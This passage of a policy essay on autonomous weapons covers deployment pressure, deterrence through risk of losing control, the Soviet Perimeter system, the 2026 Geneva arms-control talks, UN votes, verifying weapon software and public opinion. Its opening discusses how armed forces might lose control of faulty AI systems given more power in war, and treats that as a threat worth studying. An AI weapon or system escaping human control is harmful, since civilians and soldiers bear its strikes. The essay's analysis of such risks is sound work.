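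Armed forces short of time and money may deploy a system before making it safe. A weakened government may also hand AI systems work that its officials and officers can no longer do, such as coordinating forces. Doing so would give a faulty system more information and power. Failures may also be harder to notice and stop in a war zone, where several AI systems and many people are reacting to one another. The paper treats this last argument as the most speculative.

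The paper doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, and it describes the link to loss of control as a priority for further work, not as a finding. All three arguments also depend on smaller powers obtaining very capable AI. They could download models whose developers have published the weights, or get weapons from a great power that wants to test them. According to the paper, such tests are likely to speed up military competition between great powers, so an unsafe weapon in a small war could affect much larger rivals.

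The effect of deployment pressure depends on how much safeguards reduce a weapon's speed or capability, which the paper leaves open. Commanders generally want weapons they can rely on, so at war they may prefer the safer version if it performs nearly as well. The pressure to win may outweigh that preference if the reduction is large.

Existing cases suggest that commanders value predictability, at least when mistakes would kill their own people. After the US Army's Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, American commanders barred them from firing without specific approval. Ukrainian tests of drones that attack everything they find have remained rare, partly because of the danger to friendly troops. In the strike on Zaporizhzhia, however, Russia apparently sent a drone that nobody could recall into an enemy city. I suspect commanders will tolerate unpredictable weapons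 mostly where mistakes would harm someone else. If so, their caution protects soldiers much better than it protects civilians.

### Loss of control as a threat

A state might also want its enemy to fear that the state could lose control. The American economist Thomas Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance" in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). No one believes a government that promises to start a nuclear war over a small island, but it can credibly do something that might lead to war, such as sending troops into a crisis that neither side fully controls.

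Suppose an island is worth 50 points to an attacker and 80 to its defender, and each would lose 1,000 points in a disaster. A threat of certain disaster isn't believable, because the defender would lose 1,000 points to save 80. Now suppose the defender can save the island with a weapon that has a 6% chance of causing the disaster. If the defender uses it, each side loses 60 points on average, which is more than the island is worth to the attacker and less than it is worth to the defender. The threat to use the weapon makes sense for any chance of disaster between 5% and 8%.

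Nobody knows the chance this precisely for an autonomous weapon that has never fought. If the attacker thinks it is 1%, the threat fails. If it is really 20%, the defender would lose 200 points on average to save 80. The two sides may also estimate the chance differently, because the defender has the test results and the attacker has only rumours and advertising.

Schelling also pointed out that a threat needs a matching assurance. The attacker must believe that the danger will end if it backs down. Troops can withdraw, but a drone swarm that has stopped obeying orders will keep striking after the attacker has agreed to leave, so the attacker gains nothing by leaving. An uncontrollable weapon may therefore deter an attack but be nearly useless for ending one.

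The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, resembled an extreme version of such a threat, but it left the final step to human officers. It was meant to ensure nuclear retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), the leadership would activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the military command, a few duty officers in a deep bunker could launch special rockets that would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic version, but the leadership decided against it.

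The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could hardly deter an enemy that didn't know about it. Its defenders say it was meant to let leaders wait when a warning was uncertain, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died. That would have made a mistaken launch less likely. The argument is plausible, but it depends on the officers and sensors making no errors at a moment when errors would have been very hard to correct.

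The case for automatic retaliation is much weaker in an ordinary battle. Nuclear explosions are hard to confuse with anything else, but jamming could set off a drone force programmed to attack when it loses contact with headquarters, even if headquarters is intact. Jamming is routine, so the enemy might trigger a massive attack without meaning to.

An uncontrolled weapon can deter more safely if it threatens only those who enter a fixed area, as a minefield does. Nobody supervises the mines, but an army can avoid them by staying out. Autonomous weapons confined to an empty area on the defender's side of the border would work similarly. A swarm that could wander into the enemy's cities would endanger the enemy even if the enemy never attacked, which would give the enemy a reason to destroy the swarm first.

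There is little evidence on whether threats that rely on a risk of losing control work. Since 1945, nuclear-armed states have fought each other only in limited clashes, but historians disagree about how much of this was due to fear of losing control and how much to luck. If states make such threats often enough, some will end in an actual loss of control.

### The Geneva conference

If both sides would be better off holding back, they could agree to do so. Governments mainly discuss this under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties. They have discussed autonomous weapons there since May 2014, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots: UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). Decisions require consensus, so any one country can block them.

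On September 4, 2026, after 30 days of meetings over three years, an expert group agreed on elements for a future instrument, including human judgement and control. At a meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded major changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. RBC-Ukraine reports that American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement for a person to check targets that AI had identified.

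Governments then had to decide at a review conference in November whether to turn this text into a treaty. On October 22 a group of 50 states called for a strict mandate to negotiate, with 25 days of talks in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama pressed for a treaty within a year.

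Russia said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should decide how to keep weapons under human control. The United States also preferred national controls. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said it proposed taking five years just to agree on a mandate, RBC-Ukraine reports. China wanted a mandate that everyone could accept, and by November China, Ukraine and Iran were among the countries that supported or were open to a new protocol, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*.

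Reports conflict on the positions of France and Germany. The Guardian's earlier report lists both among the 50 states that wanted a negotiating mandate, but Antena 3, citing a later Guardian report, lists them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that opposed a binding law. They may have been willing to negotiate but hoped for a non-binding result, or they may have changed their positions.

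Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the text weakened during the last night. Under the draft at about 2 a.m. on November 21, states were to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. Løvold, who works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States, but diplomats quoted by The Guardian said the Americans had looked for a compromise while Russia deliberately stalled.

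The result is a two-year mandate to develop an instrument by 2028. The experts can recommend that it become a binding protocol, according to Anews, but every party would have to agree. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that one could see the glass as half empty. I think the pessimistic view is closer to the truth, because Russia and the United States have given up nothing and their armed forces can deploy whatever they like in the meantime.

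The consensus rule prevents the CCW from imposing a treaty that binds Poland but not Russia. Such a treaty could leave Poland holding back while its rival deploys, which is the worst result for a country in the deployment dilemma. But the rule also lets the countries with the most to gain from deploying block any limits.

### What the UN votes measure

Large majorities in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, have voted for action on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The resolutions differed in wording, and none was binding.

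| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| First Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The 2023 figures come from the United Nations, the 2024 figures from Human Rights Watch, and the last figures from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In October 2026, 163 states again voted in the First Committee for a resolution calling for negotiations, according to the Red Cross.

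Most of the countries in these majorities have no such weapon to give up, so the votes overstate the support that matters most. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre lists Ukraine, Poland, Romania, the three Baltic states, China, India, Israel and Turkey among the countries that abstained in December 2024. Several of these countries face a serious threat or are investing heavily in military AI, and they would lose most if they held back alone. Ukraine's readiness to consider a protocol in November 2026 suggests that such countries may still accept limits, provided those limits also apply to Russia.

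The United States has moved away from international rules on military AI. It supported a broader resolution on the subject in 2024 but voted against a similar one in 2025, which passed by 167 votes to 5. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

Another resolution in December 2025 demanded that people keep control of nuclear command systems. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Yet the American, British and French governments had promised in 2022 to keep people in control of nuclear launches, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed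 on the same principle in 2024. So a government can oppose a resolution and still support the restraint it describes. The nuclear promise was also relatively easy to make, since neither president wanted a machine to take that decision, while holding back a useful drone is much harder.

### Checking a rival's software

Even governments that want an agreement would have trouble checking that others comply with it. Satellites can count missile silos, but two drones that look identical may differ only in whether their software waits for a person's approval. A country could show inspectors the version that waits and install the other one overnight.

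Slow detection makes cheating more attractive. In the repeated version of the dilemma, restraint can survive if the chance of another round is at least 50%. If cheating goes unnoticed for one extra round, that chance must be at least 71%.

Inspectors could read the software, but a country that reveals how its weapon recognises targets also reveals how to fool it. Inspections might also show two rivals that they are almost equal, and in the race models that knowledge makes both less careful. Governments are likely to refuse such inspections even if they intend to obey the agreement.

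Physical limits are easier to check than software. Inspectors can measure a fuel tank, count warheads, or see whether a drone has an antenna for receiving a stop order. An agreement could require that antenna on every armed drone, or limit the range of drones without it. The antenna would not prove that a drone obeys orders, and it would be useless under heavy jamming, but a rival could not break the agreement with a software update alone.

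Wreckage can provide evidence after an attack. Ukrainian specialists could read the code from Zaporizhzhia because the module was not encrypted. A country that expected others to examine its wreckage would probably encrypt its modules, but an agreement could treat a missing log or an unreadable module as a violation in itself.

Some arms treaties have worked fairly well without strong verification. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) because consensus there was impossible, and they did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. Many countries destroyed their stocks of mines, and even some that never joined the ban used fewer of them. But in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the mine ban because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined. A ban on autonomous weapons without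 Russia and the United States might also last only until its members felt they needed the weapons.

Another approach is to reward a rival for its restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which a country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer if both sides gain more from keeping it than from breaking it. But when being ahead is very valuable, the pact works only for leads of certain sizes. It is also hard to imagine enemies such as Russia and Ukraine exchanging military technology in the middle of a war, when the pressure to deploy is greatest.

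### What the public will accept

Public opposition could restrain a government even without a treaty. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people that Ipsos conducted in January 2026 in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal, with different amounts of human control.

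Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in all nine countries. Support was higher for non-lethal uses and fell as automation increased. But people who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions did not generally reject the other uses. Belief that AI is beneficial was the strongest predictor of overall support, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy.

People who saw greater risks in AI were more likely to support its military use, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had expected. The researchers suggest that some respondents may regard a dangerous technology as one their country must have. This is the reasoning of the deployment dilemma, so warnings about AI weapons could increase support for building them.

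The survey came before the strike on Zaporizhzhia and did not include Ukraine, Russia or Israel. It also asked about general uses, not about what people would accept during an invasion. Public unease may therefore discourage a government from deploying fully autonomous weapons in peacetime, but it is weak evidence that the same public would object if it faced a real threat.

### Preparing while the talks continue

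The United States is building an organisation for autonomous warfare faster than governments at the Geneva talks can write rules for it. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is supposed to start work by October 1, 2027, while the governments have until 2028 to develop their instrument. By then the command will have staff, weapons and plans that any limits would disrupt, so its officers will have reasons to argue against limits.

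The command could also make the weapons safer. The Patriot crews of 2003 were poorly trained and had high turnover, and a permanent organisation could keep experienced operators together and learn from near misses. But Chinese and Russian planners can't easily observe such improvements. They will see the command and the Pentagon's request for $55 billion for autonomous warfare, and are likely to prepare for American weapons with few limits. Publishing the revised Directive 3000.09 would help a little, because they could see which limits the Pentagon claims to follow.

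Britain is debating how much a person must do when a machine selects a target. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". But it said this involvement could consist of setting a weapon's limits in advance, for example on a ship that might have to fire at incoming hypersonic missiles before a person could react. In *Proceed with Caution* (2023), a House of Lords committee replied that the government should define autonomous weapons and ensure human control throughout their use. The government declined to adopt an official definition.

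The ministry's ship is a good example of when to let a weapon fire without approval for each shot, because the threat is fast and the weapon is confined to the sky around the ship. The Lords' concern is also reasonable, because the same phrase could cover a drone that searches a city for an hour after someone has drawn a box on a map. Britain did not join the 50 states that called for a negotiating mandate, and at the September meeting it asked only for a way forward with broad support. If British forces set narrow limits on each mission, they will reduce the danger from their own weapons, but a rival that can't see those limits has no reason to copy them.
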